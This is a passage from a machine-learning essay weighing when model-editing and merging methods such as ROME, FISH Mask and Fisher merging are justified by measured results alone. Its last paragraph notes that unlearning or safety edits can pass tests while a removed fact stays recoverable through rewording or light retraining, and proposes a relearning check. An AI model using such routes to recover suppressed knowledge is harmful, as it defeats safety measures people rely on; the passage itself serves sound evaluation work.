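An engineer may reply that none of this matters if the intervention works. ROME reliably changes facts even when it edits different layers from those where causal tracing locates them. FISH Mask saves storage whether or not the weights it selects are specific to the task, and a merged model is useful if it scores well on all its tasks.

Using the ranking is justified, even without an explanation of the network's behaviour, when the result is easy to measure and the ranking beats simpler choices at the same budget, such as random weights, biases alone or a plain average. By this standard, Fisher merging and FISH Mask have good support, but GEM's ratio does not.

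Good test results are much weaker evidence of success in unlearning and safety work, where an edit must also hold for prompts that nobody has tested. If an edit in one layer only overrides a fact that other layers still hold, the model can pass every test and still reveal the fact when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further. Researchers can check for this by briefly retraining the edited model on related material that doesn't state the fact, then measuring whether the model recovers the fact sooner than one that never learned it would acquire it.
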